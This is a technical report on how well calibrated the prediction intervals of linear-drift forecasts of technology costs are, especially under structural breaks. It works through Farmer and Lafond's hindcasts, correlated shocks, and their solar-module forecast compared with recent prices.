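# Calibration of Linear-Drift Forecasts of Technology Trends Under Structural Breaks

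## What is a drift forecast, and how wide should its interval be if the trend never breaks?

A linear-drift forecast predicts a technology's future cost or performance from its past values. The forecaster calculates the average percentage rate at which the quantity has grown or fallen and extends the series at that rate. The forecaster then puts an interval around this central path, meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, often 95%. People make such forecasts for the price of solar panels, the number of transistors on a chip and the computation used to train AI models.

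Forecasts are calibrated when outcomes occur as often as the stated probabilities imply, so 95% intervals should contain the outcome about 95 times in 100. For drift forecasts, calibration depends heavily on whether the rate of progress stays the same, and a change can't be predicted from past averages. This section starts with the case of no change because the correct width then follows from a short calculation, and some common methods produce intervals that are too narrow even when the trend holds perfectly.

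### From constant percentage change to a straight line

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the general form of this pattern for the cost p of a technology at time t as

p(t) = p(0) · e^(µt)

where µ is a constant rate of change, negative if the cost is falling. Taking natural logarithms of both sides, and writing y for log p, gives

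y(t) = y(0) + µt

which is a straight line with slope µ. The logarithm turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. A doubling adds 0.69 to y whether the quantity goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

Real series do not lie exactly on the line, so a forecaster needs two numbers to describe each one. The drift, µ, is the average change in the logarithm per period. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the random part of that change. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of solar modules has an annual drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The cost therefore falls about 10% in a typical year, and a one-standard-deviation surprise puts it about 16% above or 14% below the trend. Milk production in the United States has a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02. DNA sequencing has a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83, so its cost more than halved in an average year, but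 the size of the change varied widely from year to year.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Across the 53 technologies with a statistically significant rate of improvement, Farmer and Lafond found that a linear fit on drift accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. They suggest that technological investment may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid progress may amplify fluctuations, but they know of no reason to have expected the relation in advance. The fastest-improving technologies therefore generally need the widest forecast intervals.

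### Intervals, coverage and sharpness

The forecast horizon, τ, is the number of periods between the date a forecast is made and the date it is for. The estimation window, m, is the number of past changes used to estimate drift and volatility, so a window of ten annual changes needs eleven annual observations. Technology series are short, and many of those that Farmer and Lafond collected have only 15 or 20 points.

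A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. Some textbooks call this a "confidence interval". Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, prefers the first term because a confidence interval normally concerns a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the slope of a trend, whereas a future value is still random when the forecast is made. Chatfield also notes that a prediction interval usually concerns one date at a time. If a forecaster publishes a 95% interval for each of the next ten years, the probability that at least one outcome falls outside its interval is well above 5%.

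Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a given stated level. Calibration is broader and applies to every probability a forecaster might state. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues call a method calibrated if a fraction p of the events to which it assigns probability p occur. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single outcome is either inside the interval or outside it.

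Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) adds a second criterion, sharpness, which is the narrowness of the forecast distribution. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. In the paper's simplest example, one weather forecaster observes the current state of the atmosphere, and the outcome then varies around a known mean with variance 1, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 units either side of that mean. A second forecaster ignores the state of the atmosphere and always quotes the long-run climate, which has variance 2 and an interval of 2.77 units either side. Both intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time, but the narrower one is more useful for planning. The paper therefore recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while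 keeping them calibrated. A drift forecast's interval can be too wide or too narrow, but the recipes below mostly make it too narrow.

### Breaks and shocks

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series. In this report, "break" alone means a break in drift, in which the average rate of change shifts to a new value and stays there. For example, Farmer and Lafond recount that the construction cost of coal-fired power plants historically fell, until the trend reversed around 1980. After a break in drift, the distance between the old trend line and the actual series tends to grow each year.

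A series can also break in level, jumping once and then resuming its former slope, or in volatility, where the scatter of the changes grows or shrinks while their average stays the same. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, uses the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro to show how much a change in volatility can matter. Estimating volatility from ten years of daily data up to August 2009 gives a 95% interval of 1.350 to 1.486 dollars per euro for a date four weeks ahead. Using only the data from January 2008 onwards, which include the financial crisis, gives 1.306 to 1.530, an interval about 65% wider around the same central forecast.

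A single large shock differs from a break in drift, which is a change in the average growth rate. In October 1987 the logarithm of the S&P 500 share index fell by 0.245, while the standard deviation of its monthly changes from 1950 to 2009 was 0.042. A fall of more than five standard deviations should practically never occur in 714 months of normally distributed changes, so it is evidence that the shocks have heavier tails than a normal distribution, but not by itself evidence that the average growth rate changed. Forecasters need later data to tell the two apart. An extreme change followed by ordinary ones suggests a shock, while a run of changes centred on a new average suggests a break in drift.

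A large shock may be indistinguishable from a break in level in the data. If shocks are permanent, as in the model that follows, both produce one unusually large change, after which the series continues from its new level. Telling them apart then requires outside knowledge, such as a record that the definition of the quantity changed that year.

### The random walk with drift

The usual model behind a drift forecast is the random walk with drift:

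y(t) = y(t−1) + µ + n(t)

Each period, the series changes by the drift µ plus a new random shock n(t), which has mean zero and standard deviation K. The series has no tendency to return to its earlier path after a shock. If a cheaper manufacturing process lowers the cost more than usual one year, the next year's change starts from that lower cost.

To estimate the drift, the forecaster averages the last m changes. All the intermediate values cancel in this average, leaving

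µ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

where the hat marks an estimate. So the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points of the window. Nau warns that this makes it very sensitive to how much history the forecaster chooses to use, and his share-index chart shows the problem: the 1950s, the 1970s and the 1980s would each have given quite different growth rates.

The forecast for τ periods ahead starts at the latest observation and adds τ times the estimated drift:

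ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + µ̂τ

What actually happens, if the model is right, is y(t) plus µτ plus the sum of the τ shocks that have yet to arrive. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves the forecast error:

error = τ(µ − µ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The error has two sources, and their variances can be worked out one at a time.

The first source of forecast error is the future shocks. Each has variance K², and the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of τ shocks has variance K²τ and standard deviation K√τ. This is the "square root of time" rule of finance, under which the standard deviation is twice as large four periods ahead as one period ahead. More past data does not reduce this part of the error.

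The rest of the variance comes from estimating the drift. The estimate is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its variance is K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so a forecast τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m.

The mistake in the drift comes from past shocks and the accumulated error from future ones. Since the shocks are independent, the two variances add:

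variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also describe the terms as accumulated future noise and estimation error. An experience curve relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production, with cost falling by a fixed percentage at every doubling. They show that a forecast from such a curve has exactly the same error variance as the drift forecast if production experience grows at a constant rate.

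At horizons much shorter than the window, accumulated shocks cause most of the uncertainty, and the interval widens roughly with the square root of the horizon. Accumulated shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally at τ = m. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the drift contributes more, and the interval on the log scale widens almost in proportion to the horizon.

One more uncertainty remains, because nobody knows K either. The forecaster estimates it from the scatter of the same m changes around their average:

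K̂² = sum of (change − µ̂)² / (m − 1)

With few changes this estimate is itself quite unreliable, and an underestimate of K makes the interval too narrow. The correction is a standard result in statistics. If the shocks are normal, the forecast error divided by K̂√(τ + τ²/m) follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal. The 95% prediction interval is therefore

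y(t) + µ̂τ ± c · K̂ · √(τ + τ²/m)

where c is the point that leaves 2.5% in each tail of that t distribution. For a very long window c is the familiar 1.96. It is 2.26 for a window of ten changes and 2.78 for a window of five.

Converting the interval back from logarithms turns its plus-or-minus margin into a factor that multiplies or divides the central forecast. That central forecast is the median cost, so the actual cost is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean cost is higher because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail.

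### A worked example

Suppose a quantity has a volatility of 0.2 a year, estimated from ten annual changes, and the forecast is for five years ahead. Then τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/10, or 7.5. The square root of 7.5 is 2.74, and multiplying by 0.2 gives a standard error of 0.55 on the log scale. Multiplying that by 2.26 gives 1.24, and e to the power 1.24 is about 3.5. The interval runs from the central forecast divided by 3.5 to that forecast multiplied by 3.5.

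A forecaster who treats both the drift and the volatility as known would use a half-width of 1.96 × 0.2 × √5 = 0.88, or a factor of about 2.4. Allowing for uncertainty in the drift raises the factor to 2.9, and also using the t distribution raises it to 3.5. With an estimated drift of 0.3 a year, the central forecast is 4.5-fold growth over five years. The interval with both adjustments runs from 1.3-fold to about 15-fold growth, while the interval with neither runs from 1.9-fold to 11-fold.

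The narrow 95% interval contains the outcome only about 86% of the time, even when the model's assumptions hold, so it misses about one forecast in seven instead of one in twenty. The shortfall grows with the horizon, as the following figures show for the same volatility and window.

| Horizon (years) | Full 95% interval, factor either way | Interval without estimation error, factor either way | Actual coverage of the interval without estimation error |
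|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 86% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 20 | 33 | 5.8 | 71% |

If the volatility is 0.2, ten annual changes support a full interval of a factor of 33 either way at twenty years, although an interval that wide may look useless for planning.

Measuring more often improves the estimate of volatility but not the estimate of drift, whose uncertainty depends on how many years the data span. If the forecaster had monthly data over the same ten years, with independent monthly shocks, there would be 120 changes instead of ten. The horizon would become 60 periods and each shock would be correspondingly smaller, so the formula would give exactly the same variance as before. The better volatility estimate would lower the factor from 3.5 to about 3.0.

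It is easy to leave out estimation error by accident. R Documentation's *rwf {forecast}*, the manual page for a command in a forecasting package for the statistical language R, states that its standard errors allow for uncertainty in the drift, unlike those from fitting the equivalent model with the more general ARIMA method. Two commands can therefore return intervals of different widths for the same model. Nau's notes leave out uncertainty in the drift and only scale the one-period error by the square root of the horizon. This matters little for his share index at short horizons, because with a 713-month window the drift term adds less than 2% to the variance twelve months ahead.

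Chatfield considers it usually adequate to put estimated parameters into the interval formula that assumes known parameters. He reasons that errors in the model's structure generally do more damage than errors in its parameters. He grants that parameter error could have a non-trivial effect in samples of fewer than about 50 observations, especially at long horizons. Most technology series have far fewer observations than that, and forecasts for them often reach ahead by half the length of the data or more, so his general advice does not apply to them.

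### When the coverage is exact

The interval with Student's t has exactly its stated coverage under these conditions:

- the drift is the same throughout the estimation window and up to the forecast date
- the volatility is the same throughout
- the shocks are independent of one another and normally distributed

Under these assumptions, the result holds for any true drift and volatility, at any horizon, and for a window as short as two changes. Farmer and Lafond therefore divide each forecast error by its own K̂√(τ + τ²/m). The scaled errors for milk and transistors, even at different horizons, should then all follow the same distribution, so dozens of short series can be pooled into one test.

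The t distribution makes coverage exactly 95% on average over many windows, but not in each one. Some windows happen to contain unusually small shocks. With ten changes, the estimated volatility falls below 61% of the true value in about one window in twenty, and an interval based on an estimate at 61% covers the outcome only 83% of the time. Windows with unusually large shocks produce intervals that almost always cover the outcome. A forecaster with a single series cannot tell from the data alone whether a quiet past was luck.

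Some of these conditions matter more than others. Non-normal shocks are fairly harmless at long horizons. When Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with heavy-tailed shocks, the heavy tails increased forecast errors mainly at short horizons. Dependence between shocks is more serious, because if a good year tends to follow a good year, the shocks add up faster than √τ suggests. For solar modules, with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 past changes, the formula for independent shocks gives a probability of under 2% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Farmer and Lafond allow for positively correlated shocks and put the probability at about 5%. The formula has no term for the error that a change in the drift itself adds.

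### Why not fit a straight line to time?

Many people forecast a trend by plotting the logarithms against time and fitting a straight line by least squares. The model behind this method looks almost the same:

y(t) = y(0) + µt + e(t)

The two models differ in their random term. In the regression model, e(t) is a temporary departure from a fixed line, independent from one period to the next, so a technology that is unusually cheap relative to the line this year is no more likely than usual to be cheap relative to it next year. In the random walk, the current value includes every past shock. The random-walk forecast therefore starts at the latest observation, while the extended regression line may pass well above or below it.

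If the forecaster knew the line exactly, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard deviations of the error e(t) on either side of it at every horizon, so an interval for fifty years ahead would be no wider than one for next year. The teaching note *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* derives this result and adds that most economists regard such intervals as too optimistic in practice.

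Estimating the line makes the interval widen again. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that with estimated parameters the forecast variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon in both models. But the amounts are very different. For a line fitted to n observations, Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the variance as approximately

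σ²(1 + 4/n + 12τ/n² + 12τ²/n³)

where σ is the standard deviation of the departures from the line. The term in τ² has n³ beneath it, so it stays small for a long time. With eleven annual observations and a scatter of 0.2 about the line, the 95% interval is a factor of about 1.9 either way at five years and a little over 3 at twenty. The random walk with a volatility of 0.2 gave 3.5 and 33.

A given series follows at most one of these models, and Clements and Hendry worked out what happens when the forecaster picks the wrong one. They simulated 100 periods of a random walk with a drift of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%, then fitted a straight line to time. The conventional formula gave an average standard error for the slope of 0.043 percentage points, but the fitted slopes varied between simulations with a standard deviation of 0.51 percentage points, about twelve times as much. They showed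 algebraically that, on random-walk data, the formula's standard error is too small by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of observations. The data depart from the fitted line in long, slow swings, but the formula counts each point on a swing as independent evidence about the slope.

On a random walk, a fitted line estimates the drift less precisely than the plain average of the changes, which uses only the two end points. The line's slope has a variance of about 6K²/5m, compared with K²/m for the average.

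The opposite mistake, assuming a random walk when the data follow a fixed line, makes the interval too wide. When Clements and Hendry generated data around a fixed line and applied the random-walk model, the reported standard error of the growth rate was about ten times too large. On their one long historical series, the net national income of the United Kingdom from 1870 to 1993, intervals from the fitted line were generally too narrow and those from the random walk too wide. Farmer and Lafond found their technology series too short for the usual statistical tests to distinguish between the models, and chose the random walk partly because it forecast better, especially at short horizons. The random walk is also the more cautious assumption for someone who has a dozen data points and no strong reason to believe in a fixed line.

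Another mistake is to draw the forecast band from the confidence interval for the slope, by extending the lowest and highest growth rates in that interval from the latest observation and shading the area between. This band covers uncertainty about the average growth rate but omits future shocks. In the worked example, the drift has a standard error of 0.2/√10, or 0.063 a year, so its 95% confidence interval extends 0.14 a year either side of the estimate. Over five years, this gives a band that extends a factor of 2.0 either way, while a correct prediction interval extends a factor of 3.5. The band contains the outcome about 78% of the time.

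At one year ahead, the same band contains the outcome only 49% of the time. An error in the estimated drift has little time to build up in one year, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the next shock, which the band does not account for.

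## Have such intervals covered what happened to past technologies?

Real technologies may not meet the conditions under which the interval formula gives exact coverage, so a forecaster needs to know how often such intervals have contained the actual outcomes in the past.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with thousands of hindcasts, which are forecasts made from past data without using later data. The intervals were too narrow when the formula assumed independent shocks. A version that allows for correlated shocks gives wider intervals, and these matched the forecast errors well, but Farmer and Lafond chose their width using those same errors.

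### The data

The study began with annual series for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They cover chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond used the series they could find. A few record prices instead of costs, and the data don't adjust for large improvements in the quality of some products, such as television sets.

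They then kept only the technologies that were improving. For each series they tested whether the average change in the logarithm of cost was below zero, and they dropped the 13 that failed at the 10% significance level. These included crude oil, motor gasoline, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which had a drift of +0.13 a year. Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 are chemicals.

### How the hindcasts worked

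For each technology, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of data, which contain five annual changes, and calculated the drift and volatility from them. They forecast every later year in the series, then moved the window forward by one year and repeated the process. A series of 20 annual costs yields 105 forecasts. Five changes make a very short window, but a longer one would have left far fewer forecasts to check. The 53 series produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

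Two forecasts made in successive years share four of their five past changes and most of the future years they cover, so one unusual year can make dozens of forecasts inaccurate. Standard significance tests assume independent errors and would therefore greatly overstate the evidence from the 6,391 forecasts.

To get around this, Farmer and Lafond generated artificial series with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones and ran the same hindcasts on them. They repeated this thousands of times to measure how much the pooled errors vary by chance when the model is true. If the real errors lay outside that range, the model was wrong.

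### Errors were larger than the formula predicts

The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as predicted. However, they were about twice as large as the formula predicts at a given horizon, and the simulations showed that chance could not account for the gap. The short window does not explain it either, because the prediction already allows for the larger scaled errors that result from estimating volatility from only five changes.

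If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, a nominal 95% normal interval misses about one outcome in six instead of one in twenty. The true standard deviation is then 1.41 times the assumed one. The interval extends 1.96 assumed standard deviations either side of the forecast, which is only 1.96/1.41, or 1.39, true standard deviations. A normal variable falls within 1.39 standard deviations of its mean about 83% of the time.

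An interval based on Student's t with five past changes is wider, but the same shortfall reduces its coverage to about 88%. A forecaster would have to widen either interval by 41% on the log scale to restore 95% coverage.

### Allowing for correlated shocks

Farmer and Lafond's explanation was that good years tend to follow good years. They changed the model so that part of each shock carries over into the next year:

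y(t) − y(t−1) = µ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

Here v(t) is a new independent shock each year, and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year's change. With θ = 0.63, a shock that cuts the cost by 10% this year cuts it by roughly another 6% next year. Successive changes have a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²), or 0.45, and changes two or more years apart are uncorrelated.

The central forecast stays the same, but the interval widens because each shock eventually moves the series by 1 + θ times its original size. For long windows and horizons, Lafond and colleagues show that the error variance grows by a factor of approximately

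(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

This factor is 1.5 for θ = 0.25 and 1.9 for θ = 0.63, and it cannot exceed 2. In short windows, correlated shocks also make the volatility estimate somewhat too low, because neighbouring changes resemble each other and so lie close to their own average.

Most of the individual series are too short to estimate θ reliably, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all technologies. They estimated that value in two ways and got very different results.

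They first estimated θ directly from each series. They discarded eight series with estimates close to 1 or −1, which suggest that the model does not fit. Of the 45 remaining series, 35 had a positive θ, and the average weighted by the number of forecasts was 0.25.

They also estimated θ from the forecast errors and got 0.63. They simulated the data with many values of θ and looked for the one that made the simulated squared errors equal to the real ones, on average over the 20 horizons.

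To compare the two values, they measured how far the distribution of scaled errors was from the predicted Student's t distribution, using three definitions of distance. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets that were further from the prediction than the real data.

| Value of θ | How they obtained it | p-values on the three measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | directly from the series | 0.001, 0.002, 0.011 |
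| 0.63 | by matching the forecast errors | 0.21, 0.16, 0.20 |

So they rejected 0.25 and accepted 0.63. They rejected independent shocks (θ = 0) even more strongly than 0.25.

Annual averaging could fully explain the smaller value, θ = 0.27, which is the plain average of Farmer and Lafond's direct estimates. Many of the series record average costs over a year, and Farmer and Lafond point out that averaging a random walk creates correlation between successive changes even when the underlying shocks are independent. For a cost that moves continuously, this correlation is exactly 0.25, which corresponds to θ = 0.27. Averaging can't account for the larger value of 0.63.

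### Longer horizons and longer windows

Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, even at the 10% level. At longer horizons, the forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about progress, and costs tended to end up higher than forecast.

Only nine of the series are long enough to supply forecasts 20 years ahead, and milk production in the United States supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. The bias may be real, but the data provide little evidence about whether it would appear in technologies unlike milk production.

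Farmer and Lafond also varied the length of the window from 4 changes to 16. Forecast errors fell with every increase, at about the rate the model predicts for constant drift. If drift changed often, the errors should eventually have grown with the window, because older data would be misleading.

The drop in errors with longer windows is some of the study's best evidence that breaks are not constantly ruining the forecasts, but it is weaker than it looks. Farmer and Lafond divided errors by estimated volatility, and a longer window improves that estimate too. At ten years ahead with independent shocks, the expected squared error after this scaling falls by a factor of 5.6 as the window grows from 4 to 16 years. Better drift estimates account for a factor of only 2.2, and better volatility estimates for the rest. Fewer than a third of the technologies have enough data for windows longer than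 16 years, so the study provides little evidence on whether 30 years of history beat 15.

### Experience curves gave similar results

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on experience curves, which predict cost from cumulative production. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

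The experience-curve forecasts used the true future production of each technology, which no real forecaster would have, but this information improved them only slightly. When the drift forecast was too high, the experience-curve forecast was usually too high by a similar amount. Cumulative production tends to grow along a smooth exponential path, so it provides nearly the same information as the date.

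If unexpected changes in production growth had caused most of the misses, a method given actual future production would have avoided them. Most of the misses must instead have come from unexpected changes in how cost responded to production, or in influences such as input prices that neither model includes.

Lafond and colleagues found the same conflict when estimating the parameter for correlated shocks. Their direct estimates averaged 0.19, but matching the forecast errors gave about 0.4. The matched value also changed with the window and the maximum horizon, which would not happen if the model were right and its parameters constant. They took this as a sign that the process was changing over time or that they had specified the model wrongly. They used 0.19 for simplicity and found the forecast errors compatible with it.

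The choice affects published intervals. In a later forecast of solar module prices, Lafond and colleagues used θ = 0.23 for the drift model, whereas Farmer and Lafond had used 0.63. For the same data, the lower value makes the interval about 13% narrower on the log scale.

### How strong is the evidence for calibration?

Farmer and Lafond conclude that the errors of technology forecasts "can be reliably predicted". The most obvious reservation is that they chose θ to make the predicted errors as large as the real ones, so agreement in average size is not a test. But a single value of θ predicted errors of about the right size at nearly all of the 20 horizons, and the pooled errors had the predicted bell shape. Neither result was guaranteed, since it was possible that no value of θ would fit.

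They reply that a single parameter estimated from more than 6,000 forecasts should be reliable. But the forecasts overlap, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. A stricter check would choose θ using half of the technologies and count how many outcomes for the other half fall inside the resulting intervals.

A few long series also dominate the pool, because the number of forecasts rises with the square of a series' length. Milk alone supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, and milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules together supply more than half. Farmer and Lafond found that the results did not change qualitatively when they gave each technology equal weight or when they dropped a random half of the technologies.

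The selection of technologies is harder to correct. Farmer and Lafond tested for improvement over each whole series, including the years that the hindcasts treat as unknown. If a technology's cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten, forecasts from the middle of that series would be very wrong. But the series would probably show no significant improvement overall, so the study would exclude it. The test therefore tends to remove the breaks that cause the largest forecast errors. Someone forecasting a new technology can't apply the same filter, because they are trying to find out whether the improvement will last.

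The sources of the data may also favour steady trends. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, since their series are examples that earlier authors had published to illustrate experience curves. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those series end just before the oil price rises of 1973, which made the raw materials for many of these chemicals more expensive.

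Calibration across a pool of technologies doesn't imply calibration for each one. If 95% intervals cover 99% of outcomes for half the technologies and 91% for the other half, they still cover 95% of the pool. Farmer and Lafond think it likely that θ differs between technologies, as drift and volatility do, and the direct estimates of θ average 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.35. They say they can't establish whether the model is well specified. Anyone who applies the pooled value of θ to solar modules or computer chips is assuming that the technology is typical.

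### Does the correction stand in for breaks?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that several of their series contain clear breaks. They did not model these breaks, but their hindcasts include whatever errors the breaks caused. They think breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

If so, the value of 0.63 may reflect errors from changes in drift as well as correlation between one year's shock and the next. The gap between 0.63 and the direct estimate of 0.25 suggests this, as does the variation in Lafond and colleagues' matched value. When Farmer and Lafond used the correlated model to improve the central forecast, the best θ rose from 0.26 for one year ahead to 0.40 for two years and 0.66 for ten. A fixed correlation between neighbouring years would give the same θ at every horizon, so the rise suggests that growth may have stayed above or below its average for several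 years at a time. But the improvement in the forecast was only a few per cent even at one year ahead, so the data do not determine these values very precisely.

Breaks in drift and badly estimated drifts make the errors in these hindcasts grow with the horizon τ in much the same way, so this growth can't be used to tell them apart. The squared error from a break grows as τ². With a window of five changes, most of the predicted variance beyond five years comes from the drift-estimation term, τ²/5, which also grows as τ².

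Short horizons are more informative because a break has had little time to add to the forecast error. Drift would have to change by about 1.1 times the volatility to double the error variance one year ahead, but by only half the volatility to double it at 20 years. For solar modules, the 20-year figure corresponds to a slowdown from a 10% annual fall to about 2.5%. The real errors at one and two years were, if anything, slightly larger than the correlated model predicts, so breaks alone are unlikely to explain the shortfall. Real correlation probably contributes, and so may heavy-tailed shocks, which matter most at short horizons.

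The cause matters when the correction is used with a longer window. Correlated shocks roughly double the variance whatever the window, but the error from a break doesn't shrink as the window grows, while the rest of the variance does. With 33 past changes and a 20-year horizon, the same break of half the volatility would make the variance about four times as large as the formula predicts, and the correction can at most double it. Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 still worked reasonably well for windows of up to 16 changes, which suggests that breaks of this size were not typical of their technologies. The value 0.63 probably includes an allowance for the average effect of past breaks. If so, the interval is wider than necessary for a technology that has no break and too narrow for one that has a large break.

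### The 2013 solar forecast against recent prices

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity. They used the drift, volatility and window given earlier, with θ = 0.63.

For 2025, twelve years ahead, the formula gives a central forecast of $0.25 per watt and a 95% interval from $0.05 to $1.23, in 2013 dollars. Assuming independent shocks would have narrowed the interval to between $0.07 and $0.85.

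This is hard to check because solar modules have no single price. According to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price*, even the standard long-run series joins three sources and switches in 2010 to benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), published by the International Renewable Energy Agency, reports those European prices by module type. In 2025 dollars, high-efficiency modules cost $0.15 per watt in 2025, while bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides and have most of the market, cost $0.27. The cheapest category cost $0.07 in early 2026. An article excerpted by Human Progress puts overall module prices at about $0.09 at the end of 2025.

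The data also need adjusting for inflation. DBnomics' *Implicit price deflator for gross domestic purchases*, an index of U.S. prices, was 95.9 in 2013. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis puts it at 127.2 in 2025, so a dollar in 2025 bought what about 75 cents bought in 2013.

| Price | In 2013 dollars per watt | Forecast probability of a price this low or lower | Inside the 95% interval with θ = 0.63 | Inside it with independent shocks |
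|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifacial, Europe, 2025 | 0.20 | 41% | yes | yes |
| High-efficiency, Europe, 2025 | 0.11 | 17% | yes | yes |
| Modules in general, end of 2025 | 0.07 | 6% | yes | no |
| Low-cost, Europe, early 2026 | 0.05 | 5% | yes | no |

Every price is below the central forecast and inside the published interval. Depending on the measure, the price fell by 0.12 to 0.21 a year on the log scale, faster than the 0.10 that Farmer and Lafond projected. This error is in the opposite direction to the bias in their long-horizon hindcasts. Without the allowance for correlated shocks, the two lowest prices would have been just outside the interval.

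The actual price was within the forecast interval, but this was an easy test because the interval was so wide. It ran from a 94% fall in price to a 50% rise, so the top was about 25 times the bottom. A single success is also very weak evidence that such intervals contain the actual outcome 95% of the time.

Some of the recent fall in module prices may not last. Dardour and colleagues attribute the low prices to oversupply and intense competition, with Chinese manufacturers often selling at or below the cost of production. Market prices then rose by 5% to 14% in early 2026. In a random walk, every change is permanent, but a fall in price caused by thinner profit margins can reverse when factories close. The cost of making a module has probably stayed closer to the central forecast than the lowest prices did.

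### Other forecasts have also been too confident

Intervals have also been too narrow in forecasts of things other than technology costs. Farmer and Lafond note that several studies found this when forecasters set the width from residuals, the differences between a fitted model and the data used to fit it. They cite Makridakis and Winkler's 1989 work on errors outside the fitting period.

The drift model shows why this happens. With five past changes, the average squared residual is 0.8K², because the drift is estimated from those same changes. The average squared error of a one-year-ahead forecast is 1.2K², or 50% larger. This gap arises even if the model is correct and nothing about the technology changes.

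Energy experts have done no better on the examples that Farmer and Lafond give. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. A wide enough interval would have covered the true cost, but forecasts that err in the same direction for decades also need a different central estimate. Individual experts' ranges for the future cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with Farmer and Lafond's interval for modules, although electricity costs include much more than the module. In another survey, the probabilities that experts gave for modules costing less than $0.30 per watt in 2030 were broadly similar to those from the drift model.

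Forecasts of how much energy a technology will supply may be less reliable than forecasts of its cost. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend, and they gave no forecast interval for production. The growth of wind power changed abruptly around 1988. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth of nuclear power in 1980 would have predicted far more of it than one who used data up to 2013.

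## What does a break in the trend do to the interval?

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts pool technologies with steady trends and technologies with clear breaks, so the average coverage is of little use for judging how a single break affects a single forecast. Under the drift model, the harm to a forecast depends on the size of the break relative to the volatility, the forecast horizon, and whether the break comes after the forecast is made or is already in the data behind it.

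### A break after the forecast

Suppose the drift changes from µ to µ + δ, starting s periods after the forecaster publishes the forecast. The forecast line keeps its old slope, and from then on the outcome moves away from it by an average of δ per period. At any horizon τ beyond s, the forecast therefore has a bias of

bias = δ(τ − s)

The accumulated shocks still have a standard deviation of K√τ. If the break comes immediately (s = 0), a horizon four times as long doubles that standard deviation but quadruples the bias, so even a small break eventually produces a bias larger than the interval.

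If a break equal to the volatility (δ = K) starts immediately, and the forecaster knew the old drift and the volatility exactly, the forecast τ periods ahead has a bias of Kτ and a 95% interval that extends 1.96K√τ on either side. Four periods ahead, the bias is 4K and the interval extends 3.92K, so the distribution of outcomes is centred just outside the interval and slightly fewer than half of outcomes fall inside. The table also gives coverage for intervals that allow for estimation error, with a window of ten changes.

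| Periods ahead | Drift and volatility known | Drift estimated, volatility known | Both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| 4 | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| 9 | 15% | 41% | 51% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 24% | 34% |

Nearly all the misses are in the direction of the break. At four periods, the outcome has a 52% chance of being beyond the interval's limit on that side, compared with the 2.5% the forecaster had allowed.

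Coverage falls more slowly after a break when the interval allows for error in the estimated drift. The term for this error, K²τ²/m, grows with the square of the horizon, as the squared bias does. It is meant to account for chance errors in the estimate, but the extra width also helps the interval cover outcomes after a break. With a ten-change window, coverage levels off at about 20% at very long horizons instead of falling to zero.

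This protection is accidental, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. After the same break, coverage at nine periods is 51% with ten past changes but about 25% with 40. A longer record narrows the interval by reducing uncertainty about the past drift, but the interval still assumes that the future drift will be the same.

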